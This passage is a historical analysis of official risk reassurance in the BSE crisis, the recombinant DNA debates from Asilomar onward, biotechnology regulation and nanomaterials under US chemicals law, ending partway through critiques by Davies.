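Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", destroys the brains of cattle. It spread through feed made from the remains of other cattle. Although it came from a farming practice rather than an invention, it resembles a new technology because the infectious agent was new and nobody knew whether it could harm people. Scientists still disagreed about whether a misshapen protein could cause an infection.

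The BSE case is unusually well documented. The BSE Inquiry (2000), chaired by the judge Lord Phillips, had access to ministries' internal papers and published its evidence along with its report. It was asked to judge the official response up to 20 March 1996 by what people knew at the time, which gives some protection against hindsight. Hugh Pennington, a bacteriologist who reviewed the 16-volume report for the London Review of Books, found its thoroughness more remarkable than its £27 million cost.

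British government vets identified BSE in cattle in November 1986. For the first half of 1987 their superiors restricted what they could tell outsiders, partly out of concern for exports. Ministers learned of the disease that June. By the end of the year the ministry's epidemiologist had traced it to the animals' feed, and in July 1988 the government banned that feed for cattle and sheep.

It was harder to tell whether people could catch the disease. On 24 February 1988 MAFF's most senior civil servant recommended that the ministry slaughter sick cattle and compensate their owners, because nobody could say that the disease was harmless to humans. The minister, John MacGregor, hesitated, partly because of the cost. MAFF then consulted the government's chief medical officer, who asked for a committee of experts. Slaughter became compulsory in August, and until then farmers could still sell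 visibly sick animals for food. According to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, the agriculture minister Nick Brown told MPs that ministers had known of officials' concerns since February 1988 and had not shared them with the public. Brown was a Labour minister describing a Conservative government, but he was summarising a judge's findings.

The expert committee, chaired by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, reported in February 1989. It relied mainly on a comparison with scrapie, a similar disease that had affected sheep for more than two centuries, apparently without harming people who ate them. If BSE was scrapie in cattle, it would probably behave in the same way. The committee therefore thought it "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health", but added that if this was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

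For years afterwards, ministers and officials repeated the reassuring half of that judgement but seldom the rest. In November 1989 the government banned the use of cattle brain, spinal cord and some other organs in human food. The ban was sensible and probably the most important precaution the government took, but MAFF presented it to the public as little more than a convenient way to carry out the committee's advice.

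In May 1990 vets reported that a pet cat had died of a similar brain disease. Cats do not normally get scrapie, so the news weakened the comparison with sheep. The chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, announced that "British beef can be eaten safely by everyone". The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of photographers.

A common reassurance was that there was no evidence BSE had harmed anybody. This was true in 1990, but it gave little reason to think beef was safe. In related human diseases, more than ten years can pass between infection and the first symptoms, so few people would have been ill by then even if beef were dangerous.

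In December 1995, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said on television that there was "no conceivable risk". By then a 19-year-old, Stephen Churchill, had died of what doctors would later recognise as the human form of BSE. On 20 March 1996 Dorrell told the House of Commons that ten people under the age of 42 had developed a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. The government's advisers had concluded that exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban was the most likely explanation. A week later the European Union banned Britain from exporting beef to any country.

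### What the Phillips Inquiry found

The British inquiry into mad cow disease concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed that the risk to humans was remote, so they were anxious to prevent an alarmist reaction. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* (2000) quoted the report's word for their approach, "sedation", and its verdict that the campaign of reassurance had been a mistake. The article described the motives as preventing consumer panic and protecting beef exports.

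The finding that nobody lied does not clear officials of blame. Each official may believe that a risk is remote and still leave out the reasons for doubt, and listeners will then believe the claim more firmly than the evidence allows. People felt betrayed in 1996 because they had heard "safe" when the scientists had written "most unlikely".

The inquiry also found that the government had not told the people carrying out its precautions about the possible risk. The 1989 ban depended on slaughterhouse workers cutting out every piece of spinal cord, which is slow and unpleasant. Many of them had heard the same assurances as everyone else and had little reason to think the work mattered. In 1995 inspectors found spinal cord still attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed as fit to eat.

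The evidence on agencies with two missions is more mixed. The inquiry found that MAFF had no policy of favouring producers at the expense of consumers, although critics saw it as the farmers' ministry and assumed it put farmers first. Worry about exports did contribute to the secrecy of 1987, and MAFF did not bring in the Department of Health until March 1988. Still, BSE is better evidence that officials feared a public scare than that the industry had captured the ministry. The government separated the two jobs anyway, and Just Food's *UK government to respond to BSE report* credits the new Food Standards Agency with giving the independent advice that had been missing during the crisis.

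The scientists mostly contributed their authority. Ministers justified their decisions by pointing to the Southwood report, but the committee had limited its recommendations partly according to what it thought ministers could accept. An outsider who heard the same opinion from a minister and a scientist could mistake it for two independent opinions. Any adviser who later expressed doubt would have been publicly correcting colleagues and undermining the government's main defence. Experts whom a minister asks for an answer may also feel that "we don't know" sounds like a failure to do their job, even when it is the most accurate answer.

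Ministers did not have to defend these assurances for long. Six people served as agriculture minister between the identification of BSE and the announcement of March 1996, none for more than four years. The last, Douglas Hogg, had been in post for eight months when the policy collapsed. When the report came out in 2000, the Conservatives had been out of office for three years. John Major, the former prime minister, told the Commons that "all of us must accept our responsibilities and shortcomings", The Independent reported, and the party's agriculture spokesman apologised to the families.

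The Lancet's *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* observed that the media had searched the report for guilty people, while the report mostly blamed departments, committees and systems of communication. The report was probably right about what went wrong. But its findings also meant that those who had reassured the public faced much milder personal consequences than the word "disaster" would suggest, and a future minister could conclude that reassurance carries little personal risk.

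### When reassurance is the better choice

Warnings can also harm people. In October 1995 a British committee on drug safety told doctors that some newer contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of blood clots. The figure was about right, but the risk remained low. Many women read the headlines and stopped taking the pill. The following year, abortions in England and Wales rose from about 154,000 to about 168,000. The scare very likely caused much of that increase, though perhaps not all of it. Pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than either kind of pill, so some women who stopped taking the pill and became pregnant had increased their risk.

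In the 1970s, some doctors suspected that the whooping cough vaccine caused brain damage, and the share of British children who received it fell from about 80 per cent to about 30. In the epidemic that followed, doctors reported around 100,000 cases, and dozens of children died. Later research did not find good evidence that the vaccine caused brain damage. Officials who remember false alarms like this one have an honest reason to keep a weak suspicion to themselves. How they should act depends a great deal on how often alarms turn out to be false.

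Children who missed the whooping cough vaccine were exposed to a dangerous infection, whereas shoppers who gave up beef because of BSE bought chicken. A false alarm about beef would have cost farmers, butchers and taxpayers a great deal of money and done real harm to livelihoods, but it would have made hardly anyone ill. Beef sales initially fell by about 40 per cent after the 1996 announcement, and much of the trade later recovered.

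Defenders of the ministers also argue that the disease killed far fewer people than many scientists feared in 1996. About 178 people have died of it in Britain, or roughly one in 330,000 of the population at the time. By that count, "remote" was a reasonable description of the risk to one person eating beef. But nobody could have known this in 1990. The low toll depended on the 1989 ban, whose purpose the government had played down, and on the luck that the disease did not pass easily from cattle to people.

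Officials also had options besides alarming or soothing the public. Southwood's committee had already fairly summarized the danger as unlikely but very serious if it existed. A minister in 1990 could have said that beef was probably safe, that nobody would be sure for years, and that slaughterhouses had to remove the brain and spinal cord because of this uncertainty. Some shoppers would have stopped buying beef, but slaughterhouse workers would have known why they were removing those parts.

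## How was the risk of genetic engineering declared manageable?

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists warned about a hazard they might be about to create in their own laboratories, before most people had heard of genetic engineering. British ministers in the BSE years, by contrast, had to explain a hazard that farming had already produced by accident.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the new DNA each time it divides and may produce the proteins the added genes code for.

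### The scientists stop their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object because he feared that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, which also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg could not say with certainty that his staff would be safe, and he held off.

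Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed a quick way to join DNA from different sources. Scientists who heard about it at the Gordon Conference, a yearly research meeting, voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself. The signers said they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and laboratories around the world complied with their request.

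The signers said that no one had yet evaluated the hazards or found an adequate way to contain them.

### Precautions matched to guesses

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* concluded that most of the work could go ahead if the containment matched "the estimated risk" of each experiment. It conceded that the estimates would be "intuitive at first". In Frank Knight's terms this was uncertainty, not risk. The scientists ranked the experiments anyway, because laboratories needed to know which precautions to take.

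| Rating | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low risk | No pipetting by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays | Putting frog or insect DNA into bacteria |
| Moderate risk | Gloves, lower air pressure than outside, weakened host bacteria | Putting mouse or human DNA into bacteria |
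| High risk | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weak hosts | Some work with disease-causing organisms |
| Not to be done yet | None considered adequate | DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, toxin genes, or more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful |

The organisers ranked mouse DNA as riskier than frog DNA, based on a sensible but untested guess that warm-blooded animals were more likely to carry hidden viruses able to infect people.

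The South African biologist Sydney Brenner championed a second line of defence, using bacteria too feeble to live outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned both ideas into detailed guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) described the hazards as "difficult to evaluate" and made its conditions stricter than Asilomar's. It assigned each kind of experiment a physical level, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (air locks and showers), and a biological level, from EK1 to EK3. EK2 required bacteria of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 also required testing them by feeding them to animals.

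A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 would survive a one-litre spill at EK2 (10¹² ÷ 10⁸). Whether 10,000 weak bacteria could hurt anyone depended on the genes they carried, and nobody could estimate the effects of those genes.

This claim of control was relatively candid. The scientists named the hazards, called every rating provisional and listed experiments that no laboratory was equipped to do safely. They also asked for research into how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, and said molecular biologists would need help from infection specialists to do it.

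The meeting had few such specialists. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, responded when one panel presented its proposals. He asked the members who had experience of bacteria that cause epidemics to raise their hands, and they sheepishly conceded that they had too little. Donald Fredrickson became director of NIH a few months after the meeting and oversaw the guidelines. In an earlier account, *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he concluded that experts on infection would have seen how unlikely K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was to start an epidemic. The missing expertise made the rules too strict, the reverse of what happened in the organisations that Clarke and Vaughan studied.

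Fear of outside control helped the scientists agree. On the third evening a group of lawyers described negligence suits, and one remarked that the US secretary of labor might end up with authority over the research. Fredrickson writes that the scientists then resolved to show they could finish what they had begun. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, handed it out in the morning and called a vote at lunchtime, although Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had signed the call for a pause and now wanted it lifted without such detailed restrictions. The next day a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

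### What the agenda left out

The organisers of the Asilomar conference limited the discussion to laboratory accidents, explicitly excluding military uses and the genetic engineering of people (Grace, *The Asilomar Conference*, 2015). The organiser of a 25th-anniversary meeting recalled that returning participants agreed the original had succeeded only because of this narrow focus (Genetic Literacy Project, *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing*, 2015).

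Their defence is reasonable, since a group of biologists could hardly have settled the ethics of redesigning human beings in three and a half days. But people could easily mistake "this research can go ahead safely" for a verdict on genetic engineering in general, much as the headline of Gates's 2023 post seemed to cover more of AI than the post itself did.

Deliberate misuse was the most serious omission. According to the historian of genetics Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the Biological Weapons Convention had apparently dealt with the subject, but the Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret weapons programme, and members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Laboratory safety rules, such as those about air locks, do not stop a government that wants a dangerous organism. The danger may have been smaller than it sounds. David Baltimore,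 an Asilomar organiser, told Grace in about 2015 that natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than engineered ones.

Money was another gap in the discussion. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had secretly sought a patent on the Boyer–Cohen technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, self-regulation, in which a profession writes and enforces its own rules, would have looked like a way of getting rich. The scientists did see that large-scale use of the technique in industry, medicine and agriculture might bring "serious problems", but they left those for later.

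Finally, the scientists did not discuss who should decide. Science for the People, a group of politically active researchers, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely alone and asking for public participation before the pause ended. The organisers handed out copies but did not formally discuss it. The NIH committee that wrote the guidelines had one non-scientist among its 16 members, and David Hogness, who did recombinant research, led the drafting group. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977), Jonathan King, a member of Science for the People, compared this to "having the chairman of General Motors write the specifications for safety belts".

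Sheldon Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) focuses on how scientists reduced a broad public question to a narrow one about laboratory safety. Susan Wright's main argument in *Molecular Politics* (1994) is that Asilomar set the terms for later policy by treating the issues as technical and giving biomedical researchers the central role in decisions. Her *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016) traces the rise and fall of controls in the United States and Britain.

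In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, halted the higher-containment experiments and appointed a board of residents, including Krimsky, to study them. After months of hearings, the board concluded that the work could continue with some safeguards beyond NIH's, and the city made those safeguards law in 1977. Some scientists had feared that lay people would ban the research, but this board did not, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. However, its residents were unusually educated, and the city had a lot to lose by driving researchers away.

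### Twelve bills and no law

NIH enforced its guidelines by threatening to withhold grants, so companies were free to ignore them. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that the government would need a new law to regulate every laboratory, and members of the Congress then in session introduced 12 bills to regulate genetic engineering research.

The two sides agreed on more than their struggle suggests. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a paper for the House subcommittee handling the issue, Zimmerman maintains that Congress, the White House, NIH and most scientists agreed on using NIH's safety standards. The bills would have made those standards compulsory and added inspections and penalties.

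Many scientists saw this as an attack on free research. In February 1977 NIH invited leading researchers to read passages of the proposals, including the heavy penalties, and Fredrickson recalls that any remaining indifference soon disappeared. In June, 137 people at the Gordon Conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. By October one of the scientists who had called for the pause was telling Congress that the evidence no longer supported the original fears, and that it would be wiser to adapt existing safeguards against known hazards. Kennedy had by then stopped supporting his own bill.

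Universities lobbied too, mainly for federal rules that would stop towns like Cambridge from writing stricter ones. When an amendment weakened that part of the House bill, Harvard withdrew its support. The chairman of the full House committee then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement, as The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported.

People involved explained the defeat differently. Fredrickson gives weight to the scientists' appeals. Zimmerman blames scientists' misunderstanding of administrative law and a flood of amendments about minor procedures. The Crimson's 1977 review pointed to money and careers, and noted that Stanford's biochemists held $1.4 million in NIH grants for recombinant projects. The review is unsigned and hostile, and the grants do not show that anybody argued in bad faith. But it also gave a more practical reason to doubt self-regulation. Researchers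 at the University of California, San Francisco had used a biological component before NIH certified it, and had not recorded its use in the official logbook.

In 1976 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, suggested that the government regulate genetic engineering under its existing power to control communicable diseases. Zimmerman writes that officials decided this would work legally, but most thought it would set a bad precedent, because the government could then use the same power to regulate many other activities. They preferred a two-year stopgap law, which Fredrickson personally endorsed. Congress did not pass it or any of the other bills. After the guidelines changed, Fredrickson hoped that nobody would revive the attempt to pass a law.

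### The Falmouth workshop and the looser rules

By then the case for strict rules was weakening. In June 1977 NIH held a workshop on K-12 at Falmouth, Massachusetts. The strain came from a patient at Stanford in the 1920s, and living in laboratories ever since had left it poorly suited to the human gut. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported to Fredrickson that participants unanimously agreed that inserting DNA could not make K-12 cause epidemics.

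Some participants objected that his summary covered only one of the hazards they had discussed. Even if K-12 did not spread, it might pass its new genes to hardier bacteria that would. Wright sees this as an example of scientists settling on the scenario that was easiest to dismiss. Later tests also left some doubts. Some disabled strains survived longer in human volunteers than researchers had predicted. In a study for NIH, scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and found it far less infectious than the virus itself, but critics said some of the results suggested the opposite.

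NIH's new guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments, reduced containment for others and gave research institutions more responsibility for enforcement. The revision also added more members of the public to the NIH committee. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the agencies that regulated drugs and pollution to use their existing powers over private laboratories. Fredrickson welcomed this as a possible alternative to a new law.

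Wright explains the loosening of the rules mainly by politics. She argues that scientists were still uncertain, while companies wanted to profit from the technique and governments worried about losing an industry to foreign competitors. In Britain, where trade unions had seats on the advisory committee because their members worked in the laboratories, policy differed from America's until about 1978, then converged with it as industrial pressure grew there too. But evidence from infection specialists also supported looser rules at that time, so the timing does not show which mattered more. The specialists turned out to be right about K-12, but we can't tell from that whether officials would have listened to the opposite advice.

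NIH kept some power to stop unsafe work. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, tried without permission to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA. NIH restricted his grants and his access to new ones for three years. Control of funding gave NIH strong influence over university scientists, but not over companies that paid for their own research.

### The laws already in force

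The question of large-scale use, which Asilomar had put off, became urgent in 1983, when NIH approved a plan by University of California scientists to spray engineered bacteria on crops to protect them from frost. Opponents sued, and in 1984 a federal court blocked the test because NIH had not properly assessed the possible environmental effects. The White House set up a working group on how to regulate the products of biotechnology.

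The Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, published in June 1986, applied the existing-law argument to a whole industry. It compared existing laws with the products that companies were planning and concluded that "for the most part" those laws "would address regulatory needs adequately". Some products would need extra rules, but agencies could write these under statutes they already had.

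In 1977, federal agencies had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The difference was partly justified, because they were considering experiments, which few laws covered, while the 1986 group was considering drugs, foods and pesticides, which agencies already regulated. Scientists had also learned a good deal in the meantime. But the Reagan administration was trying to reduce regulation in general and did not want to hold back a young industry.

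The principle behind the Framework, which became known as "product, not process", was that regulators should look at what a product is and how people will use it, whatever technique produced it. Suppose one company conventionally breeds a maize plant to tolerate a weedkiller, and another gets the same trait by inserting a gene. The two plants may present the same hazard to neighbouring fields, so it would be odd to examine one for years and ignore the other.

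The difficulty was that the old laws were written for other products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took responsibility for food and medicine, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for pesticides and many microbes, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) for crops. USDA's main power was over plant pests. Scientists often insert genes using *Agrobacterium*, a microbe that infects plants, so USDA could treat the resulting crops as possible pests and review them before anyone planted them.

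That worked until the lawn-products company Scotts used another method. In 2011 USDA told Scotts that the agency had no authority over its bluegrass, which was engineered to tolerate weedkiller, because Scotts had used no plant-pest DNA and had fired the genes into the cells on tiny metal particles. The grass could grow and spread just as it would have if made with plant-pest DNA, so in practice USDA was regulating the process after all. The agencies also quarrelled. Fredrickson writes that by 1990 the EPA was refusing to attend their co-ordinating committee until it was reformed.

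The FDA applied the principle to food in May 1992. It announced that it knew of no information showing that engineered foods "differ from other foods in any meaningful or uniform way", so it would treat them like any others. Developers would judge whether a new food was safe, and could consult the agency before selling it but did not have to.

A later lawsuit uncovered memos in which FDA staff had argued that genetic engineering and traditional breeding carried different risks. In 2000 a judge nevertheless upheld the policy, deferring to the agency's expertise. The FDA proposed in 2001 to require advance notice, but it never finished the rule. Companies still appear to have consulted the agency about every engineered food crop they have brought to the American market. They had a commercial reason to do so, since few supermarkets would stock a food that the FDA had not reviewed.

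### How animal feed got into taco shells

Existing law caught some problems with StarLink maize but missed others. The maize's developer had given it a gene for a protein that kills insects, and the EPA had authority because the protein was a pesticide. In 1998 the agency noticed that the protein, like some allergens, broke down slowly under conditions like those in the stomach, so it allowed farmers to grow StarLink only for animal feed and industrial use.

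In September 2000 a laboratory working for campaign groups found StarLink DNA in taco shells from American grocery shops. Kraft recalled the shells, and other companies withdrew about 300 more products. Farmers had planted StarLink on less than 1 per cent of American maize land, but it was mixed with the rest of the harvest in lorries and silos. Some farmers said nobody had told them about the restriction. British slaughterhouse workers had been in a similar position in 1989.

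The EPA had used an old law to identify a possible hazard and impose a control, as promised in the Framework. But the control depended on thousands of people keeping two kinds of identical-looking grain apart, and nobody had shown that they could. Campaigners discovered the failure before any regulator did. Government doctors then tested the blood of people who had reported reactions after eating maize products, and found no sign that StarLink was responsible. The EPA stopped approving crops for animal feed alone.

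### Europe's halt and a court ruling in 2024

The European Community's 1990 legislation regulated the process of genetic modification, an approach the United States rejected. Anyone releasing a genetically modified organism needed approval, whatever its traits.

This did not reassure Europeans. The European Commission approved Monsanto's weedkiller-tolerant soybeans for import in April 1996, two weeks after British ministers admitted that BSE had probably infected people. Many consumers had just learned that official assurances about food could be wrong. Approvals had stopped by October 1998, and the following June five governments declared that they would block new ones until the rules were tighter. The halt lasted until May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel found in 2006 that the European Union had caused undue delay but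 did not decide whether the crops were safe.

In 2020 the US Department of Agriculture rewrote its crop rule to focus more on a plant's characteristics. The new rule exempted plants with certain small genetic changes that a conventional breeder could have produced, and let developers decide for themselves whether their plants qualified. Farm and environmental groups sued. On 2 December 2024 James Donato, a federal judge in California, struck down the rule. He ruled that the department had not justified the exemptions or adequately explained why it had abandoned earlier plans to use its powers over harmful weeds. The older rule, based on plant pests, came back into force.

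Donato's ruling concerned the department's reasoning and is not evidence that the exempted plants were dangerous. But 38 years after the White House group found existing laws adequate, the courts and USDA still disagreed about how one of those laws covered engineered crops.

### A good safety record and lasting distrust

The hazards that worried Berg's group in 1974 have not appeared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Grace's report calls them "effectively nonexistent" and says experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. Researchers in thousands of laboratories have since used the technique, and drug companies have made insulin with it since the early 1980s.

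The early absence of accidents proved little because researchers worked under strict containment. The decades since NIH relaxed the rules provide much better evidence. Students now use open benches for experiments that would once have required a sealed laboratory, and no known epidemic has resulted. This is strong evidence that accidents with ordinary laboratory strains are unlikely to cause epidemics, but weaker evidence about the risk of deliberate weapons, which nobody tests in the open.

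Fredrickson argued in 1991 that this record should play no part in judging the Asilomar meeting, since the participants could not have known it. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee, argues in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the caution was prudent and delayed the research by no more than two or three years. In his view, it also encouraged the public to believe that scientists would be frank about later hazards, and he contrasts this with the "overly optimistic reassurances" about British beef. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) credits the scientists with four decades of successful self-regulation, which it attributes partly to their openness with the press and other disciplines. The blog post *Asilomar '75* (2008) quotes Berg's verdict from *Nature* that the meeting began "an exceptional era for science".

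The record on crops is good but less complete. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed about 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that engineered crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten these crops since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten far less of them, and found no differences attributable to the crops. The committee supported the principle behind the Framework, recommending that regulators consider how novel and potentially hazardous a plant is, regardless of how it was made.

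The same committee found that weeds resistant to the weedkiller glyphosate had become a major agricultural problem. In 1997 scientists at Monsanto, which sold both the chemical and the crops that tolerated it, had argued that such resistance was unlikely to evolve. Farmers sprayed the same chemical on the same fields year after year, and the few weeds that survived multiplied. British regulators had set aside roughly this problem in the 1990s as a matter of farm management. The resistant weeds did far more damage than any direct effect of the plants on health.

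J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona State University, argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that letting scientists govern themselves may win public acquiescence and protect their autonomy in the short run, but has produced "reactive distrust" in the long run. He is more concerned with this distrust than with whether the scientists were right. People who had no say in a decision have little reason to support it when something goes wrong.

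A Pew Research Center survey published in 2015 found that 88 per cent of the American scientists it questioned thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, but only 37 per cent of the public agreed. It is harder to show that Asilomar caused this distrust. People with diabetes inject insulin from engineered bacteria without much protest, although it came out of the same laboratories under the same rules. Suspicion has centred on food, where shoppers saw little benefit to themselves and, in the United States, usually had no label to help them choose. Europeans were also suspicious, even though their laws required special scrutiny of engineered crops, so self-regulation cannot be the only cause.

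Hurlbut's argument works better for the later decisions than for the 1975 meeting. NIH eventually held public hearings and added lay members to its committee. The public mainly wanted to know whether they were eating engineered food, but the FDA treated the answer as unimportant because it judged that the product was not meaningfully different. In 2016 Congress partly overruled that judgement, and since 2022 American food companies have had to disclose bioengineered ingredients.

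## Did existing law cover nanotechnology, as regulators said?

In 1986 the White House argued that existing laws could handle biotechnology. Twenty years later American and British regulators made much the same argument about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres across. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. By 2008 shoppers could buy more than 600 products that their makers advertised as using nanotechnology, including sunscreens, tennis racquets and socks treated with silver to stop them smelling.

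In 2009, EPA's web page *Nanotechnology under the Toxic Substances Control Act* described the main American chemicals law as "a strong framework" for preventing unreasonable risks. But in January of that year, the agency's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* had stated that there was too little information to fully assess the risks of nanomaterials. Both statements could be true if the law let the agency obtain the missing information, but critics doubted that it did.

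### Why size matters when the formula stays the same

Regulators usually measure a dose of a chemical by weight. But the body reacts with a solid particle mainly at its surface, and a gram of fine powder has more surface area than a gram of coarse powder. If you grind a round grain into 1,000 round grains a tenth as wide, each has a hundredth of the original surface area, so together they have ten times the original.

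A gram of titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint and toothpaste, has about 7 square metres of surface when its grains are 200 nanometres wide and about 70 when they are 20 nanometres wide. Its chemical formula, TiO₂, is the same at both sizes. The smaller grains also have a larger share of their atoms at the surface, where atoms have fewer neighbours to bond with and tend to react more readily.

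Size also affects where a particle can go. According to GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2010), a review by the US Congress's auditors, animal studies suggest that some inhaled nanomaterials travel along nerves in the nose to the brain. Shape matters too, because scavenger cells in the lungs can swallow short particles but not stiff fibres longer than themselves. This is one reason asbestos is dangerous.

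Well before the products reached shops, experiments on rats had suggested that particle size mattered. In 1985 scientists at the chemical company DuPont reported that rats developed extra lung tumours after breathing pigment-sized titanium dioxide for two years at 250 milligrams per cubic metre of air. In 1995 Uwe Heinrich and colleagues in Germany found tumours in rats that breathed a nanoscale version at about 10 milligrams per cubic metre. The comparison exaggerates the effect of size, because Heinrich's rats breathed the dust for 18 hours a day instead of six, and most of it had a different crystal structure.

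The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) later pooled several such studies and found that the particles' surface area predicted the tumours better than their weight did. In 2011 it recommended a workplace limit of 2.4 milligrams per cubic metre for ordinary fine titanium dioxide and 0.3 for the nanoscale kind.

Smaller particles are not always more dangerous. Nanoparticles often clump together in water or soil, and researchers presume that some become less risky when they clump. But manufacturers coat many of them to prevent this.

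### What Britain's academies advised in 2004

The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology in 2003. Their report, *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* (2004), concluded that most nanotechnologies posed no new risks to health or the environment. A nanoscale feature on a computer chip, for example, is fixed in place. The academies worried about free nanoparticles and nanotubes that people might breathe in, swallow or absorb.

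In 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that European chemicals law treat a substance in nanoparticle form as a new substance, so that its makers would have to assess it again. They also wanted an independent scientific committee to approve nanoparticle ingredients before companies put them in consumer products. Until more was known, they said, factories should treat the particles as hazardous, and nobody should deliberately release them to clean up polluted land or water.

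The academies thought regulators could work within existing laws if they changed what counted as new, and did not ask for a separate nanotechnology law. The government agreed that more research was needed but declined to pay for the dedicated research centre the academies had proposed.

### How EPA decided that size did not count

In the United States, the same question depended on the wording of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The Act requires a company to notify EPA at least 90 days before it makes or imports a chemical that is not on the Inventory, the agency's list of chemicals already in commerce. Companies can generally make a listed chemical without giving notice. So if a nanoscale form of a listed chemical counted as the same chemical, its maker did not have to notify EPA.

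EPA published its answer as a draft in July 2007. The final version, *TSCA Inventory Status of Nanoscale Substances* (2008), starts from the Act's definition of a chemical substance as one "of a particular molecular identity". The Act does not define that phrase, and EPA took it to cover the kinds and numbers of atoms in a molecule, the bonds between them and their arrangement in space. Diamond and graphite, both pure carbon, are therefore different substances, and so are two crystal forms of titanium dioxide.

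EPA regarded a particle as only a collection of molecules, so a smaller particle contained the same substance. The agency had never used particle size to distinguish substances on the Inventory, and it decided not to start. Officials acknowledged that a nanoscale form might have different physical and chemical properties, but those differences did not affect its molecular identity. Nanoscale titanium dioxide therefore counted as an existing substance, and its makers did not have to notify EPA.

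Under this reading, a company with an entirely new chemical had to notify EPA whatever the size of the particles, but once the chemical was on the Inventory, the entry covered every size. If the first company made only a coarse powder, a second could make the nanoscale form without notifying EPA.

Some nanomaterials did count as new chemicals because their arrangement of atoms matched nothing on EPA's list of existing ones. These included carbon nanotubes (sheets of carbon atoms rolled into tiny cylinders) and fullerenes (hollow carbon cages). Some manufacturers misunderstood this, so EPA published a notice about nanotubes in October 2008 to correct them. It also ordered one nanotube maker to control exposure and run tests, because the company's notice lacked the information needed to judge the product's safety. According to EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances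 Control Act*, the agency has reviewed more than 160 new-chemical notices for nanomaterials since 2005. The old law therefore covered nanotubes, the nanomaterial that worried toxicologists most.

### The objections of Davies and Maynard

J. Clarence Davies, a political scientist and former EPA official, wrote the original version of what became the Toxic Substances Control Act. In *Managing the Effects of Nanotechnology*, he recalls that he began his study believing no new law was necessary, but changed his mind as he learned about the technology and the weaknesses of existing statutes.

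Davies (2008) objected to EPA's decision to ignore size mainly because size defines a nanomaterial and makes it behave differently. He argued in *Nanotechnology Oversight* that EPA had in effect decided to have no nanotechnology programme under the Act. But he conceded that EPA might have read the law correctly, since the Act's definition of a chemical substance mentions only molecular structure. If so, the fault lay mostly with the statute, though officials were still wrong to call it a strong framework for nanomaterials.

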